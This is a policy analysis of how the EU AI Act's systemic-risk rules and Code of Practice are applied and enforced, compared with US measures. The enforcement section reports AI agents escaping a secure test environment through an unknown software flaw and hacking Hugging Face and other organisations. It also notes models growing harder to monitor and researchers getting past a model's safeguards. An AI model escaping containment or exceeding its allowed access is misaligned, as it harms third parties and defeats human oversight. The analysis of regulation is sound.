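Most of the available figures on compliance costs are for rules other than Article 55. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article about the Code, quotes an estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office for a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. Compliance would cost roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that. The estimate is almost no help in predicting the cost of testing a frontier model for its ability to help build a weapon, which could be much higher.

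Wooster reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on compliance, equal to 355 people working for a year, and that the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024. Meta spent those hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, and the $6.7 billion cannot include fines under Article 55 of the AI Act, whose duties began only in August 2025. Nagrath is also concerned about compliance costs but does not estimate them.

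A useful estimate would include only the costs beyond what the company would spend on safety anyway. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* took this approach for models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. But it dates from December 2023, before the EU adopted the Act and a year and a half before the final Code, so it could not cover the detailed measures developers now have to plan for.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer needs 30 extra people for its EU duties, at €300,000 each, or €9 million a year. That is 0.03% of a large company's €30 billion turnover, and equal to 18% of the training bill for a start-up whose only large model cost €50 million to train. The staffing figure is invented, but it would have to be many times too low for the duties to be a serious expense for Google. The start-up has a much stronger complaint, even with the Code's relief for small companies.

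The time needed to comply may matter more than the money. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most model evaluations. That is a significant delay if a developer leaves the tests until the end, since Anthropic's chief executive considers even six weeks "very substantial" in the AI race. A developer that plans ahead can run many of the tests alongside its other work on the model.

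The leading developers had also promised to do much of this before the EU required it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, equates the Code's frameworks with the safety policies companies already had. It describes the reports that go to the AI Office as "basically system cards", which are the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

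That comparison slightly understates how far the Code goes beyond existing practice. AI Frontiers notes that companies typically checked only whether a model's test results had crossed a capability threshold, whereas signatories must estimate the risk itself. Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can judge the results independently. Practice and the Code may also differ on external testing. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's terms with the practice of the same eight developers.

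A company can also rewrite its own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. As a signatory to the Code, it is still committed to stopping when it finds a risk unacceptable. The EU's rules are therefore more burdensome partly because they make promises harder to withdraw, which is also a large part of the rules' value.

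American states have begun to regulate the same developers through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's rules and the companies' own frameworks.

| Rules | Risk assessment | Incident reporting | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Full assessment before release, lighter tests during development | Signatories: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No general audit; signatories normally need outside model evaluations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
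| Company frameworks | The developer's own tests and thresholds | No common deadline | At the company's discretion | None under the framework itself |
| California: SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None; developers disclose their use of outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

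California and New York ask for the same basic thing as the EU, a written account of how the developer manages severe risks and evidence that it follows it. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than the Code's for everything except a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so it would be inconsistent to call the EU's incident reporting extreme but not New York's.

The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm than the state laws do. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Code also covers the manipulation of large populations, which may involve no identifiable incident. The EU's rules also apply to smaller companies, because the main duties in both state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with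 more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

The EU and American state rules differ most in their penalties. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €30 billion up to €900 million, hundreds of times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. Actual fines may be lower, but companies have to plan for the maximum. The critics are right that the EU is far tougher here than the American states. Whether it is too tough depends on how large a fine has to be to influence a company that spends tens of billions on data centres, though $1 million is plainly too little.

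Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, find that evidence from Europe's technology rules is mixed on the broader claim that such rules stifle innovation. They report more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially by smaller firms.

One weakness of the Code is that it does not make clear how rigorous a developer's evaluations must be. It requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. A signatory that tests its model as well as its competitors do may therefore still fall short, and it cannot be sure by how much. The AI Office could remove much of this uncertainty, without lowering the standard, by saying which methods it accepts.

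## Has American pressure changed the rules?

American pressure has not visibly changed the systemic-risk duties. The four duties in Article 55 are the same as before Trump returned to office, and the EU kept to its dates for applying and enforcing them. The voluntary Code of Practice became lighter in some places and stricter in others after the American letter of April 2025, but much of the softening had come before the letter. The EU's biggest retreat, the Digital Omnibus, postponed rules for a different class of AI, and Europeans had asked for that delay too.

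The US government, American developers and European industry often wanted the same changes, so a change that the US government wanted is weak evidence that its pressure caused the change. A change that only the US government had asked for would be much stronger evidence, but the table lists none.

| Rule | What happened | Who had asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI liability proposal | The Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025 | Industry groups |
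| Safety and Security chapter | Some measures softened and others strengthened by July 2025 | Developers and the US government wanted it lighter; civil society groups wanted it stricter |
| High-risk duties | Postponed by 12 to 16 months in July 2026 | European companies, several governments, Mario Draghi and the US government |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Extended in July 2026 | The Commission |
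| Article 55, the compute threshold and the 3% maximum fine | No change | The US government and European companies had wanted the duties paused |

### The Code before and after the American letter

The Code's drafters had already loosened it considerably in the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, about six weeks before the press reported the American letter. According to LexisNexis (2025), they moved from prescriptive rules towards expected results and dropped the key performance indicators, which were specific tests of whether a company had kept a commitment. They also removed the target for engineering hours that industry had attacked.

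The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains many of its changes in drafters' notes. It no longer required developers to re-evaluate models every six months. It also dropped a requirement to define risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", because that requirement contradicted each company's freedom to define its own tiers. A shared scale would have let the AI Office compare companies' limits, so removing it made a common risk level harder to reach.

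The notes mostly attribute the changes to feedback from stakeholders. Developers had complained that checking whether they followed their own frameworks would create too much paperwork, and the drafters removed that check. The drafters had received 336 survey responses on the second draft and held workshops for developers, so American companies could influence the text without their government's help. CAIDP, a civil society group that took part in the drafting, warned that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

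The table compares that draft with the final text of 10 July 2025.

| Measure | Third draft | Final Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | At least one tier that the company considers unacceptable | At least one tier the model has not reached, and an explanation of how tiers determine acceptability | Softened |
| Security of unreleased model weights | At least RAND's Security Level 3, or equivalent | A goal the company sets, covering outside attackers and insiders | Softened |
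| Early assessment of a new model | Sent to the AI Office within four weeks of notifying it about the model | No separate assessment | Softened |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment not to retaliate | One example of a healthy risk culture | Softened |
| Outside testing before release | Normally required for the whole risk assessment | Normally required for model evaluations | Kept, but narrower |
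| Outside testing after release | Free access for researchers, including to versions with fewer safeguards | Much the same | Kept |
| Forecasts of dangerous capabilities | Required, as ranges or probabilities where possible | Much the same | Kept |
| Updates to the report on a model | After a material change | Also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Strengthened |
| Check on whether the company followed its framework | No review of past failures | Part of the regular review | Strengthened |

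The final chapter has ten commitments where the draft had 16, but the drafters merged several instead of abandoning them.

The drafters' clearest concession was to drop Security Level 3 as a minimum. RAND, an American research organisation, designed that level to stop capable attackers without state backing. The change gave developers the kind of flexibility that the US Mission had asked for. But developers had also complained that earlier drafts were too prescriptive, so the drafters might have made the same change without the Mission's letter.

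The early assessment would have given the AI Office a detailed look at a model well before release, including the developer's forecasts and testing plans. Losing it reduced oversight, but the drafters had already said in March that they expected to streamline that part of the Code further.

In March, the drafters dropped both the six-monthly updates and the check on past compliance. By July they had restored a version of each, although the US Mission had asked for less prescriptive commitments in the meantime. They also kept outside testing, one of the industry's main targets. The drafters may have traded some concessions for others, but they did not simply move towards the American position.

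*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. The four specified risks were a compromise that barely covers fundamental rights, and the reported American complaints do not explain that choice.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

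The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act. The proposal mainly concerned high-risk AI systems. The duties for sensitive uses like recruitment were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products like medical devices were due to begin a year later.

The Commission wanted these duties to start once technical standards and other guidance were ready, with a deadline for each group. Parliament and the member states instead turned those deadlines into fixed start dates, 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

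EU lawmakers had to act quickly, because the old dates would otherwise have applied. Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026 and its final position on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). When Spain proposed adding a new ban, Belgium told the Council of the EU that it supported the aim but did not want the proposal to delay the law. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It took effect three days later, less than a week before the old dates would have applied.

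The law also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies must comply from 2 December 2026. The bans cover systems with inadequate safeguards as well as those built to produce this material, so they could affect developers of ordinary image generators.

#### The effect on general-purpose models

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) leaves the systemic-risk duties unchanged. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act or the Commission's powers to investigate and penalise model providers.

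The only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer use that paragraph to approve a code through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, and give it general validity across the EU. This removes a possible way of giving the 2025 Code more legal force, but the Commission had endorsed the Code without using it. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate, and must now publish the result.

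Signatories did not lose a legal advantage either. A recital in the amending law says that following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. This is consistent with the original Act but contradicts *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

National Law Review concludes that the Omnibus mainly moved the high-risk deadlines and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. The Omnibus did slightly weaken one rule already in force, though the change has little to do with frontier safety. Since February 2025, companies had been obliged to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they need only take measures to support such knowledge. Another guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, therefore goes slightly too far in claiming that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force.

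#### More power for the AI Office

The AI Office gained powers over AI systems, the products built on models. It alone now supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

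When supervising these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. To make a company cooperate, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could pay about €4.1 million a day.

These powers do not cover Article 55, and the AI Office will have fewer duties to enforce until the high-risk rules begin. But they do give the Office more authority over the American developers that sell their own chatbots in Europe. The Commission's original proposal included wider supervision, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Some companies may prefer one supervisor to 27 national ones, but Washington probably did not ask for inspections and daily fines.

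### Who wanted the delay?

There is some direct evidence of American influence on the Omnibus. On 7 November 2025, twelve days before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a pause to parts of the Act under pressure from large technology companies and the Trump administration. A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been discussing possible adjustments with the administration. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded that it was still considering the matter and remained fully behind the Act and its objectives, but he did not rule out American influence.

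The official's account shows that the two sides talked, but not that the talks changed the proposal. European demands for a delay were public, and some were closer to what the EU eventually did.

Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, before Trump won the election. A year later he called for a pause to the high-risk stage of the Act. He was much less worried about the rules for general-purpose models, and said that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities. The Omnibus distinguished between the two sets of rules in almost the same way.

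National governments also pressed for a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, complaining that the rules were confusing and that common standards were missing. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany called for a 12-month postponement of the high-risk rules. The Commission must have largely settled its text by then, but French and German support made the delay much easier to pass, since EU laws need the approval of member states and not of the US government.

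The US Mission reportedly sought a pause in April 2025, and European business leaders requested a two-year pause in July. Both pauses would have covered the duties for general-purpose models as well as the high-risk rules. Both groups got a delay to the high-risk rules but not to the frontier rules.

The Omnibus attributes the changes to late preparation. Technical standards were behind schedule, as were the national authorities and the bodies that would check products. Manufacturers would have had to comply before knowing which standards to use or, in some cases, who would inspect their products. The Commission had an interest in citing administrative problems instead of foreign pressure, but these problems were real and would have existed without Trump.

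A less noticed change also suggests that European industry had influence. The Omnibus takes machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. This benefits European machine builders, who would otherwise have had to follow two overlapping sets of requirements, but does little for OpenAI or Anthropic.

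American companies benefit from the delay, since many sell software for hiring, health care and other high-risk uses. US pressure may also have made European leaders more receptive to arguments about competitiveness, or made the Commission act sooner. But the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties anyway. If the Omnibus was meant to satisfy Washington, it failed. Within a month, the Trump administration threatened European service companies over digital rules.

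### The withdrawn liability proposal

In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. This would have helped claimants who could not see how a system worked.

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It had prepared the announcement as part of its annual work programme, so Vance's speech in Paris the same day, in which he criticised European regulation, cannot have caused the decision, though the timing made it look like a concession. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Financial Times that week that the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive, not because of American pressure.

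American pressure may have made it easier for the Commission to abandon the proposal, but there is no good evidence that this pressure was the main reason. Trump had complained about EU tech regulation at Davos in January, and the Commission may have wanted to avoid another quarrel. But the proposal had been stuck for more than two years, industry groups opposed it, and withdrawing it fitted the Commission's wider plan to simplify EU law.

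The decision did not weaken any duty in force, because the proposal had never become law, but it may have left a gap. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, warned of "legislative gaps" after the withdrawal, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that it was unclear who would be responsible if a model already on sale hacked a website. The EU's revised product liability law covers some harm from defective software, but it mainly compensates individuals for injury, property damage or loss of data. A company might have to rely on national law if an AI model attacked its website.

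### Pressure on enforcement

The evidence that Washington changed the text of the frontier rules is weak. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the Omnibus, where an EU official confirmed talks, but European causes explain more of the result. American pressure could matter more now that the Commission has to decide whether to use its powers, because it can privately decide not to open a case, while changing Article 55 requires a public vote.

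An unnamed EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on US technology. This is a single anonymous comment about what the EU might do, not evidence that it has dropped a case. But it is more revealing than a public assurance, since the official had little to gain by making the EU look timid.

Europe's dependence on American technology would give the Commission reason to be cautious even if Trump made no further threats. Restricting an American model could disrupt European companies that have built products on it. The Commission might therefore settle for commitments from the model's developer in a case where it would fine a less important company.

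If the AI Office is slow to investigate an American developer, the cause might be pressure from Washington or a shortage of staff, particularly engineers. The office has about 125 employees, which Benifei considers far too few. The Omnibus requires that it have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

The Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026 despite earlier tariff threats, so American pressure does not always prevent enforcement. But Trump's response gave officials a better idea of what another large fine might cost European exporters. Even if they were determined to impose a fine under the AI Act, they could take that into account when setting its size.

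## How has the EU enforced the rules since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the European Commission mainly gathered information. Its AI Office sent binding requests for information to leading developers in late August. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which suggests that it had not yet opened any.

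| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission on their incidents | The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun |
| 29 August | Requests for information on safety and security | Binding, but no finding of wrongdoing |
| 29 August | Requests for information on copyright and training data | Binding, but no finding of wrongdoing |
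| 9 October | Special meeting of the scientific panel | Advisory |
| 14 October | Press report that the EU is investigating both companies | Requests for information, with no formal proceedings |
| 6 November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | More information-gathering |
| 4 December | Press report of proceedings against both companies | Planned, not opened |

### The requests of 29 August

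The AI Office sent its first formal requests less than four weeks after it gained the power to do so. A legal commentary on Mondaq divides them into two sets. In the safety set, the AI Office asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how they monitor the models once these are on the market.

The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the scientific panel on 9 October that they were providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

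The copyright set went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received copyright requests, while an AFP report in The New Indian Express says the EU had sent over 30 requests in total, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity and safety. Mondaq's version is more convincing because it explains how the Commission chose the companies. AFP's total could still be right, if imprecise, since 30-odd copyright requests plus a few safety requests is also "over 30". In either case, most of the requests were probably about copyright, because only about a dozen developers have models above the systemic-risk threshold.

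Virkkunen has since overstated what the law requires on outside testing. On 9 November she told four Portuguese news outlets that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test those models, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. But Article 55 does not specify who does the testing, and the requirement for outside evaluators comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

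She may have been speaking loosely. The difference would matter for Meta, which refused to sign the Code, but hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed it.

### What happened in the summer

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. ECO reports that more than 700 agents took part.

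Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials said Anthropic and OpenAI had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

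These incidents involved loss of human control and offensive cyber capabilities, two of the four risks that the Code tells every signatory to consider. In that respect, they are what the rules are meant to address. But the harm occurred while the companies were testing their models, and the Act is much less clear about testing than about use by customers.

The timing of the incidents could also make a fine harder to defend. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. A company fined for events in July could argue that the penalty did not yet exist, though the Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025. A fine would be easier to defend if it relied on failings that continued after 2 August, such as weak containment left unfixed or an incident report left incomplete.

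### Has the Commission opened a case?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, was the first report of an investigation. It said the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. That is a fair description, but the formal step was the request for information. Virkkunen said in Dublin that day that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Constantin notes that she did not name either company.

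Euronews also reported that the AI Office sent the August requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said in November, however, that the requests had gone to all the main AI companies. The two incidents may well have prompted the question about containment, but the AI Office evidently also put it to companies whose agents had not escaped.

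Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that by 9 November every company had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents: how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards.

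According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel had discussed this problem on 9 October, at a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that help build better AI systems (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). If developers cannot follow what their agents are doing, they will miss some incidents, so the AI Office will not hear of them.

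Virkkunen suggested that this was already happening. She told the Portuguese journalists that the two companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her complaint is compatible with the officials' account in July, because they were discussing the first two disclosures and she was discussing several months of incidents, some at other companies.

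Her complaint may have legal consequences, because Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the information it has obtained through requests is insufficient. Virkkunen did not say the office would do so. Asked what might come next, she told ECO that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations is also possible, which implies that none was open on 9 November.

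Bloomberg reported on 4 December, as relayed through Reuters in Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), that the Commission planned to start proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the plan could be delayed. Newpost's summary does not specify which duties the Commission thinks the companies may have neglected. Opening proceedings would be more serious than sending questions, but a fine would still be several steps away.

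Two days before Bloomberg's report, the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta requests for information about "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. It sent them under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Act's new ban on such systems took effect the same day.

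### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2 of the AI Act gives OpenAI and Anthropic a possible defence. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". If an agent escapes during a test of an unreleased model, the developer can argue that the Act did not apply at the time.

Lawyers have made this argument since Euronews' report, according to Constantin. Brando Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament read the law the same way. They warned of gaps after the EU withdrew its liability proposal, arguing that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected", The New Indian Express reports.

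The wording gives this reading considerable support. "Any" is a broad word, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2 still requires such work to comply with other EU law. A company whose agents hack a hospital during a test might therefore face a case under cybersecurity or data protection law, but the AI Office would not bring it.

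The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if the provider has a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. He gave cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse as examples.

Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. That duty would be hard to carry out if it began only at release. The Code of Practice is more explicit. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should take appropriate measures along the "entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model reaches the market. But the Code cannot settle the dispute, because it is voluntary and cannot extend the law it explains.

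Regnier's condition is the weakest part of the Commission's position. Article 2 does not say that the exclusion ends when a loss of control affects the internal market. If it did, a developer would learn whether the Act covered its test only after something had gone wrong. Perhaps Regnier meant that the duties apply throughout and that the Commission intends to act only on serious cases, which would make more sense. Either way, the Commission needs evidence of effects in Europe, which it asked for in its November questions.

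Some campaigners already claim, in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, that capable AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They want the rules fully enforced, so their claim needs support from the companies' replies or from the victims.

The Commission may not need to win the argument about Article 2. Harshvardhan Pandit, the Trinity College Dublin researcher, told AFP that developers must already have dealt with safety risks when they put a model on sale. On this view, the AI Office can ask what the developer did about a test result without deciding whether the Act covered the test. Suppose a model escapes from a test in July and goes on sale in Europe in September. The developer had to complete a full risk assessment before September, and the AI Office can ask how that assessment addressed the escape. The AI Office cannot use this approach if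 the company never releases the model.

The dispute therefore depends heavily on which models escaped. Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship, and if Sol was already on the European market in July, OpenAI was not testing it "prior to" its release. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a new version or an unreleased product built on the model. The exemption is a much stronger defence for a model that has never been released.

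Article 2 also contains an exception to the exclusion, for "testing in real world conditions", but a court would probably hesitate to apply it to the agents' escape. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside one. The Commission might still invoke the exception because the agents broke into real companies.

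Each side has a reason to prefer its own reading. Benifei and his colleagues want the EU to fill the gap left by the liability proposal it withdrew, and a hole in the AI Act would strengthen their case. The Commission has told Europeans that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and would rather not admit that they have a hole. Only the EU courts can decide the question, and they can do so only if the Commission takes a decision and a company challenges it.

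### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office had about 125 staff in October, according to AFP. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had earlier reported 40 people working on AI safety. The EU announced on 31 July that it had added 38 people to the office, according to an AP report relayed in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

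These totals are inconsistent, because adding 38 people to 140 would give 178. The sources may be counting different kinds of staff, or the 140 may already have included some of the new posts. The sources roughly agree on the number that matters most here, 36 to 40 specialists. That is about three for each of the dozen or so developers above the systemic-risk threshold.

Three people can read a company's answers and ask sensible questions about them, but they would struggle to repeat its evaluations, inspect its security and prepare a decision that could withstand a court challenge. The Commission could move staff from less active cases to OpenAI and Anthropic, but proceedings against two of the largest developers at once would leave fewer people to watch the others.

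The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most members work in academia and serve for two years, so they are better placed to advise on a difficult question than to run a case.

Information from inside the companies might help more, because an engineer who has seen an agent escape could report something the AI Office would not have asked about in a formal request. The Commission has launched a tool for employees to report possible violations confidentially, Financial Express says. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint could give the office the factual basis for an inquiry.

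For now, the AI Office depends largely on what developers choose to tell it. The open letter criticizes this and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. More staff would help only if they had access to the models, and the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos.

Benifei wants the AI Office to have "political backing, operational independence, resources, and technical staff". The Commission can pay for resources and staff, though it would compete for engineers with the companies it supervises. Political backing depends on what the Commission and national governments are willing to risk.

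### Is the Commission willing to use its powers?

The doubts come partly from inside the EU institutions, where one official has admitted that dependence on American technology might make the bloc hesitate. But four months of questions are not good evidence of timidity. The Commission opened a Digital Services Act investigation into Meta in 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to Arab48's *شكاوى الإعلانات* (2026). If it opens AI Act proceedings in December, that will be about five months after the first incidents. A final decision could take far longer.

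The Meta findings also show that the Commission is still prepared to confront large American companies. It issued them less than five months after Trump threatened tariffs over its July fine on Google. Meta rejects the findings and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a harder test of the Commission's resolve, because European businesses depend on their models.

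Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also proposed talks with the main frontier laboratories on how to "pace" the technology's growth, AFP reports. She could pursue the talks and the cases together, and the prospect of a fine might make the companies more cooperative. But the talks could equally tempt the Commission to accept promises of better containment and close the cases early.

National governments have become more vocal. At a meeting of digital ministers on 1 December, several called for international cooperation to keep AI under control, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which relays a Politico report. France's minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety is a matter for other parts of the world and not for Europe. Hungary had earlier proposed that frontier laboratories should have to host independent evaluators. These are useful signs of support,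 but it is easier for a minister to call for an international agreement than to back a large fine if the country's exporters might pay for it through American tariffs.

Newpost's short report on the planned proceedings mentions no response from Washington, which had only a few hours to give one. If the administration objects, presenting the cases as a purely European attack on American companies will be awkward because, as Virkkunen noted in Lisbon, several US states were already investigating too.

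## What limits does Washington itself place on frontier models?

The US government has published no limit on how much risk a frontier model may carry. But in June 2026 it imposed controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, three days after releasing them. Officials worried about a weakness in one model's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. The European Commission has done nothing as drastic under the AI Act. The administration's other measures, an executive order on vetting models before release and an accord with six technology companies, are voluntary.

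### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a weaker version of a draft he had rejected a few hours before he planned to sign it on 21 May. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), several agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government.

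The order therefore provides for a secret threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. It also means that a developer has to ask the government whether its model is above it, whereas any company can work out whether it has passed the EU's compute threshold.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was a mediocre hacker but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify.

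Developers can decline to take part in the vetting scheme, and under section 3(c) it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. Two days after the deadline, five Democratic senators wrote in a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that "many questions of implementation remain". By then the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

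### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its strongest models for cyber defence.

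Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person (quoted in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could in principle keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

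On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who could use the models, since it could approve a list of Mythos users but not the whole public.

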